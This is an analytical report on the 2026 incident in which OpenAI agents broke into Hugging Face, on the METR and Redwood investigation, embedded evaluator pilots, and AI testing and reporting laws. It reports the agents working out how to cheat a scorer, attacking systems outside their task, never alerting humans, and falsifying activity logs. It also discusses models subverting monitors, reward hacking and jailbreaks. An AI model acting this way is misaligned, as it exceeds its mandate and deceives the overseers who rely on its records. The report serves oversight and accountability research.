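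Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Using a rival company's model would have reduced the risk of collusion, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning. Doing the analysis without AI was not realistic in six days. The findings that people checked by hand or confirmed with a separate method are therefore more reliable than the counts that depend on an AI classifier.

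### What OpenAI could remove

METR and Redwood had a limited right to tell the public the general scope and conditions of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. A redaction statement like the one in METR's four-company report assures readers that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

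The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. This was an honest way to handle the limit, but readers can't check the paraphrases against the original excerpts. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, which would have interested anyone trying to explain its behavior.

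OpenAI also influenced the rest of the text by commenting on several drafts during August. In response, the authors made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They did not see OpenAI's own report before both came out on 26 August.

The investigators also admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone to create this pressure, because any investigator who hopes to be invited back has the same worry. Readers can therefore expect some softening in the report, but they cannot tell where.

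### What the outsiders added

In its first public account, in July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that this was mostly wrong. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got it. Most of those that joined the attack wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could make their cheating look legitimate.

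The evidence for this is fairly good, though the exact proportions are uncertain. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The team had no time to check these labels carefully, but the messages and excerpts in the report support the same conclusion.

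The investigators also found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but that this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts turned up between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

The falsified records matter most for future investigations. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contained false entries about what an agent had done. The entries the team found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, incident data are less useful as evidence if the systems under investigation can alter them. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security.

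OpenAI's technical report covers events that the outsiders were not allowed to examine, and some of them reflect badly on the company. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using a message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some fixes. It resumed cybersecurity testing on 7 July, and the attack began within days. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

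OpenAI therefore disclosed some unflattering facts. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but METR and Redwood could not check this part of the account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omitted the specific prompt it had given the agents and was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July. The outside investigators explained much about the agents, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI for an account of what its managers and security staff did.

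### The argument over independence

Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the work itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days, excluded what happened before and after the attack, and withheld the main model. He also asked why it had failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs. The investigators estimated a similar gap, but traced it to transcripts that ended early and to technical resets that wiped some recent activity. They noticed no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts it gave them.

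The investigators showed that the first set of transcripts was inadequate, and published an account of the agents' motives that contradicted OpenAI's original one. Some readers argued against calling the report independent at all, because OpenAI chose the questions and the period, supplied the data, could cut the text, and could decline to invite anyone next time. OpenAI could also take credit for opening itself to scrutiny. These readers described OpenAI's power fairly, but they underrated what the investigators achieved with their access.

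The investigators reply, in effect, that early access was worth having on these terms. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, note that the company added datasets at their request, and call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. They also listed their exclusions and limitations at length, and the critics drew much of their material from that list. The agreement did not prevent the investigators from raising the alarm. One of them called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay published on Planned Obsolescence.

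"Excellent" seems too generous. The openness about raw transcripts is a good precedent, but the next developer could cite this case to justify a short visit and a list of approved questions. METR's proposal of 28 July would be a better standard because it covers the causes of the behaviour and whether the behaviour fits a wider pattern.

Politicians have since asked OpenAI questions that the investigators could not ask. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley, who called the decision to continue testing reckless, opened his own investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

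Others want a permanent body. Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about this and similar incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. That is somewhat overstated for this incident, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found traces leading to OpenAI. The argument is stronger for the earlier events inside OpenAI, which had no outside victim on the same scale to report them.

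### What crash investigators can demand

Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, criticised the limits on the investigation, saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a plane crash inquiry in this way. In the United States, a manufacturer could not do this because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the airlines and of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), investigates crashes.

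NTSB investigators can enter the crash site, inspect company records and test the wreckage, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses. The board also decides how far back to look, so if mechanics had reported a fault two months before a crash, the manufacturer could not declare those reports out of scope.

The board still needs the manufacturer's help. It lets companies, unions and others with relevant expertise join an investigation as "parties", whose engineers help to examine the evidence and may propose conclusions. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the board writes the findings itself. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed this system for the board around 2000 and warned that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest. If a company is unhelpful, crash investigators have legal powers they can use.

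In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. That June, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information about the investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board responded by cutting off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering, while keeping its power to demand evidence from Boeing, whereas at OpenAI only the company could cut off access.

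Investigators can subpoena a document only if it exists. In the Boeing case, the company could find no record of who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory. Investigators of an AI incident with the same legal powers would have a similar problem with activity that the developer never logged.

The board normally publishes the factual evidence from a major investigation, followed by a final report on the probable cause and recommendations that the FAA and companies are free to reject. It can release a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit voice recording, but not the audio. It also keeps trade secrets confidential, but may disclose them to protect health and safety after hearing the company's objections. The company therefore does not have the final say over disclosure that OpenAI had over the agents' raw reasoning.

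Federal law also bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence, though they can still use facts that its investigators collected. This leaves the courts to decide who should pay, and gives companies a little less reason to dispute how the report describes the cause. No comparable law protected the METR and Redwood report, so OpenAI's lawyers had to consider how a claimant might use it.

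The NTSB is slower, however, than METR and Redwood, which published their report four weeks after agreeing terms. It usually issues a preliminary account within about a month, but a final report on a major crash often takes a year or more. Models change every few months, so developers would probably need some findings long before a full inquiry had finished.

### Confidential reports of near misses

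Aviation also has a system that works on almost opposite principles, and it grew out of a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

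The FAA set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, publish examples in a monthly bulletin, and put many reports in a public database. The FAA is not allowed to use the reports to punish the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation from another source, it usually waives the penalty for someone who reported the event within ten days, but it can still record the violation.

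This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

The published reports are useful for learning how mistakes happen, but not how common they are, because reporting is voluntary and nobody checks most of the accounts. They are also little use for publicly shaming airlines, since readers normally can't tell which one was involved.

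### Why aviation keeps both

Investigators know when an airliner has crashed. Their main difficulty is getting evidence from companies that may have to pay for the damage, so legal powers help. The public also has a strong claim to know why people died. With a near miss, however, the pilots may be the only people who know it happened. Investigators can't subpoena evidence about an event they don't know occurred, and threatening the pilots would give them a reason to stay quiet.

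Each system also makes up for a weakness in the other. Confidential reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, while public investigations ensure that the worst outcomes are not kept confidential. The TWA inquiry led to the reporting system partly because it exposed a warning that had stayed inside one company.

OpenAI had warnings of this kind in May and June. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an OpenAI staff member told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. If developers had promptly shared reports of such events, with the names removed, others could have checked their own systems, and someone at OpenAI might have connected the separate alerts before the attack. This sharing would have been separate from any incident report the law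 required a developer to send to officials.

NASA's system would need some changes to work for AI. Because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with many airlines and thousands of flights a day, a detailed account of an unusual incident could identify the company even without its name. AI engineers also have no equivalent of a pilot's licence to protect, so the promise of immunity would have to cover something else, such as dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. However, pilots may have little beyond memory to report from, while an agent's near miss can leave a detailed log. A developer that monitors its agents properly would therefore depend less on people reporting their own mistakes.

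## Embedded assessors at OpenAI: access to training, staff and model internals

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff, and so has a better chance of noticing problems before they cause damage. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

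Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Neither phrase has a settled meaning. An AI company's own researchers can usually read code, search old test results, follow colleagues' discussions and ask why someone restarted a training run. Most later argument has been about how much of this an outsider should be able to do.

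Anthropic has since brought in six METR employees to work with its internal tools and has started working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic has therefore moved faster than OpenAI, although METR's access to its internal systems and unreleased models was still limited.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals.

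### Why evaluators want to see training

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss any damage a model does while only the company is using it. In addition, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

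There is some evidence for this last concern. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. Another joint project examined reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's attempts at tasks when they score well. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions or over what OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were similarly trying to learn how a scorer worked. Testing the finished model might reveal this tendency, but would not show which part of training had produced it.

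Apollo Research proposes that outsiders carry out "training-run assessments" instead. The assessors would study copies of the model saved during training, the training tasks, transcripts of the model's attempts at them, the signals that rewarded it and the example answers it learned to imitate. They would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs. METR and Redwood had not been allowed to examine how OpenAI responded to its own warnings in May and June.

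### What Apollo, METR and Transluce are assessing

Apollo has six people working on its pilot, which is to last four months. They want to know whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. A model might do this by disabling a monitor, for example, or by tampering with the data that will train the next model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

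1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

These claims need different evidence. Apollo can't check the first without training records, or the third without logs of everyday use inside the company. It plans to work in two stages, with a public report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims.

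For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data and test results. It also promised records of interventions during training, access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and conversations with researchers who could explain the context. The words "selected" and "relevant" left much for the two sides to negotiate.

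METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can run saved checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within this one run, unlike in the Hugging Face investigation. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to another assessment of how OpenAI monitors its models. An earlier monitoring exercise produced a 61-page private report and, in October, a short public summary.

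Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). If the tests miss one of these problems, OpenAI may not know to fix it.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the raw chains of thought. They can also study selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce will publish a report, and both sides intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce warns that the pilot's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

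### Goodfire and the study of model internals

Goodfire's researchers will use its software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Much of this work, called interpretability, relies on a model's activations. A researcher might collect activations from thousands of honest and dishonest answers, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new examples, it may have detected something the model represents internally about honesty, or it may only have learned that the dishonest examples were shorter or on different subjects.

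To rule that out, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They can also run the same probe on successive checkpoints. If a pattern associated with cheating becomes stronger after the developer introduces new training tasks, those tasks are a good place to look for the cause.

OpenAI says the main objective of Goodfire's work is to monitor, debug and align training runs, and that the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That audience makes sense for debugging, because a finding that one set of tasks strengthened a certain pattern is most useful to the people who can remove those tasks, preferably before training ends. Outsiders without the model could do little with the finding, and rivals might also learn from a full description how OpenAI trains its models. Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses, but the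 public cannot expect these to be an independent judgment on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is in an awkward position to criticise it. This matters less while Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's engineers than it would if the public were relying on its verdict.

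### Studying weights without taking them away

For this kind of research, the weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works in a secure room on a computer that the developer supplies. The computer connects to a controlled interface, which the evaluator might use to run a prompt through a particular checkpoint and get the activations from one layer. The server logs the request and returns the activations. Someone checks the files before any results leave the room.

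The developer can also limit how much data leaves its systems. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection lets out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take about 1,000 days, while a table of test results would go through almost immediately. The developer would not have to trust the evaluator completely, although a small file can still contain a valuable secret about how the company trained the model.

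OpenAI's rules provide for a secure environment on its premises, and it is supplying Transluce with devices, computing power and a workspace. An evaluator working in a developer's environment may be able to run only the experiments that the interface's designers expected, and may have to ask an engineer to add a way to alter activations or retrain part of the model. Unless the system hides the evaluator's requests, the developer may also be able to see them all and tune its next model to the tests.

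The evaluator also needs to know that the interface is connected to the right model. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and let the evaluator check the model against it. The evaluator could then detect a substitution, but would not know whether the company had failed to disclose a more worrying checkpoint.

### Who controls access and publication

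OpenAI's rules on publication have changed considerably in a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers at the time. The table compares these excerpts with the terms Transluce has announced.

| Subject | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Transluce's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | Needed OpenAI's written approval | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
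| Terms of the agreement | Confidential | Transluce can describe them |
| Results from unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agreed | Transluce cannot publish them |
| Payment | OpenAI offered it to all assessors, and some declined | Transluce accepts none |

The restriction in the third row is serious because the programme is about what happens before release. Transluce could find that an internal model regularly deceives its testers and be unable to publish the result. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so somebody above OpenAI's managers should learn of such a result. Although Transluce will also publish a report, the pilot amounts to confidential inspection for the most sensitive results.

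If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company and can then take the matter to executives and the same committee. It can also approach the committee directly. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The committee's impartiality therefore depends partly on which directors serve on it. It is still a better place to take a complaint than the manager who refused access, but it is not an outside arbiter like a court.

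OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest. A company can reasonably do this before giving outsiders access to its models, although states have no such veto over members of the UN's torture subcommittee. OpenAI's rules also cover conflict disclosure and "cool off" periods, which are usually waits before someone takes a job where they could use what they have learned. Apollo Research bars its own staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

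The rules also allow a delay before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one of the principles OpenAI published in September, the company should have time to fix problems first. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw before the company has repaired it can help attackers. This reasoning supports a delay when assessors find a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but it is weaker when they find that last year's training rewarded deception. No attacker could exploit that finding, so the delay would mostly give the company time to prepare its response.

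Apollo's agreement deals with redaction in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The distinction is sensible, though hard to apply. If Apollo discovered a training task that rewarded models for hiding their actions from a monitor, OpenAI could not suppress that conclusion as embarrassing, but could ask Apollo to remove the description of the task, the scores and the transcripts. Readers would then have a serious accusation with little to support it, and OpenAI could dispute it without having to explain the evidence.

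### The right to disclose terms

To protect against this, Apollo has the right to tell the public what conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings. It calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. It can explain how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Its reports will also list the questions it could not answer. Transluce has a similar right, and plans to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and what difference this made. It will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make different developers' terms easier to compare.

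The right to disclose refused requests helps most when an evaluator finds no problems. "We found no subversion" could mean that Apollo searched thoroughly, or that OpenAI showed it only a few harmless transcripts. A list of refused requests helps readers tell the difference and gives the company some reason to refuse fewer. Detention monitors similarly announce when a government has kept them out of a building, but don't reveal what prisoners in other buildings told them.

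Readers still have to judge how much a missing piece of evidence matters, though only the assessor and OpenAI have seen it. The right also helps only if the assessor is willing to use it. A group hoping for broader access in 2027 has a reason to describe a refusal politely, much as METR had a reason to choose its disputes carefully in the four-company assessment.

### What employees can tell an assessor

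Documents and transcripts may not show what staff worry about, so an assessor also needs to talk to them. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

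Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says that the company turned off a monitor for a week to save money. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found there. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that it had asked for one and not received it, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

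OpenAI has fair reasons for wanting a rule like this. Employees can be mistaken about projects they don't work on, and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for an accusation in a public report. A formal statement is also more useful to readers than an anonymous quotation, because the company can't easily disown it. The rule does the most harm when only a few people know about a problem and nobody wrote it down, since the assessor would then depend on OpenAI to confirm something that might embarrass it.

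In a Red Cross visit, the delegates choose whom to interview, and the prisoner decides whether they may use what was said. At OpenAI, the company chooses most of the people who speak to the assessors and decides whether the assessors can publish an uncorroborated account. An engineer faces far less danger than a prisoner and can resign, but someone who wants to report a manager's mistake will still hesitate if the assessor has to notify the company first.

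Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews help outsiders because "they tell you what you're missing." She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access is hard to call "employee-like" if it includes neither interviews nor internal messages.

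OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance for frontier models, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of the technical material. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House accord commitments and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September.

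### The three dismissals

The rules on talking to staff came soon after a dispute over the same issue. In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

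The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be true. A researcher may have a duty to talk to METR and still share something that company policy forbids. The public cannot judge whether Korbak did, because it does not know what he disclosed, what his instructions were or how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes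 the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he is not neutral.

Whichever side was right, employees deciding whether to speak to an assessor have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, was about contact with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved employees might reassure the people on it, because they can point to written permission, but everyone else has more reason to keep quiet than before. A promise from OpenAI not to retaliate, like the ban on reprisals in the UN torture protocol but perhaps with an exception for secrets unrelated to safety, would do more to encourage candour than adding a few names to the list.

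### Apollo's complaint in December

The access that OpenAI described in November was soon in dispute. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

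Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

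The agreement partly supports Chen's word "initial", since the access OpenAI listed in November was for the first of two stages. OpenAI might have meant to start small and add more later. But even the first stage was supposed to include several kinds of records and more than one model. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale said the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

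If Meinke has described the access correctly, Nightingale is probably right. Apollo could still find a training task that rewarded subversion, and one clear example would disprove the claim that training gave models no such incentive. But if Apollo found nothing, it could not conclude that the rest of the training was free of such tasks. It would also learn almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion during everyday use inside the company. Access this narrow therefore cannot provide the reassurance that OpenAI presumably wants.

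The public heard about the disagreement while there was still time to change the terms. Under the confidentiality clause in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, Apollo might have needed permission to describe its access at all. Chen's irritation suggests that speaking publicly may make negotiations harder for Apollo, which still has to deal with the people it criticised. Public criticism could also hurt OpenAI, which argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting outside groups such as Apollo. That argument is much harder to make if one of those groups says it can't do its job. By 5 December the two sides had not reached an agreement.

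## Government testing and reporting laws: what officials learn and what the public sees

Apollo Research could tell the public that OpenAI had given it too little access, but had no power to require more. A legislature could require such access, but Britain and the United States have relied on developers' consent to test unreleased models, and the laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed mainly cover what companies must report.

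### Testing by consent

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to find out what frontier models could do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. It gave the institute no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Developers hand over models voluntarily, so the institute began in much the same position as the Red Cross in a country where no treaty requires the government to let it in.

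The institute's early publications varied in how much they told the public. In May 2024 it published tests of five models from major developers, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Simple jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards) worked on all five, but the institute did not disclose which companies had made the models. Six months later, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of a named model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases. So a government tester can publish an unwelcome finding about a company that cooperates with it. If the company objected, the institute could still publish whatever it had not promised to keep confidential, but it might lose access to the company's next model.

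The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models.

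Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Officials can learn little about how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses every question about them, and someone who steals or jailbreaks the model may get around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret information about weapons that they could not show to METR or Apollo.

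The public sees little of this work. NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed, and its announcement mentions no duty to publish results. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a long, critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that agents running on one of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them and did not risk losing access by publishing criticism.

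CAISI cannot force a developer to submit a model or delay a release. It is also limited in what it can publish, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review that carries no consequences is not meaningful oversight. Hatheway also notes that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd role for an independent examiner. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because officials who learn that an unreleased model can hack into power stations can at least warn the people who run them.

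### A testing framework that the public cannot read

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to set up a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. On 3 August the White House said it had met the order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. Smaller developers complained, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

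Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend than secrecy about the findings. The Red Cross keeps what its delegates see in a prison confidential, but it publishes the five conditions it sets for a visit and the circumstances in which it will speak out. To judge whether government testing is worth anything, outsiders need to know who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result. Publishing these rules would not help a terrorist the way publishing a test question on bioweapons could.

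### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely resembles it and is due to take effect in January 2027.

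The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
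| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but large developers must describe it | Optional, but large developers must describe it | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
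| What companies publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California | Under the Code, summaries of both where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties | Much the same as California | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Whistleblower protection | Specific protection for safety staff | General state labour law | EU whistleblower directive |
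| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 sets up a public channel and a confidential one. A large developer must publicly explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California Assembly analysis. If the company redacts a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the original for five years. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate a similar right to tell readers about redactions.

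A large developer confidentially sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These summaries cover the period before release, when outsiders usually know least. Incident reports go to the same office. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public can read what a company has promised but not its individual incident reports. The office will also give the governor and legislature a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incidents.

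SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. This makes the published promises more useful, because a campaigner can compare them with what the company does and complain to the attorney general, who can seek fines. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had caught xAI missing a deadline, accused OpenAI of violating this ban by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's relevant wording was ambiguous. The case shows that letting companies write their own rules makes violations harder to establish when the wording is vague.

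### Who can make a company admit evaluators?

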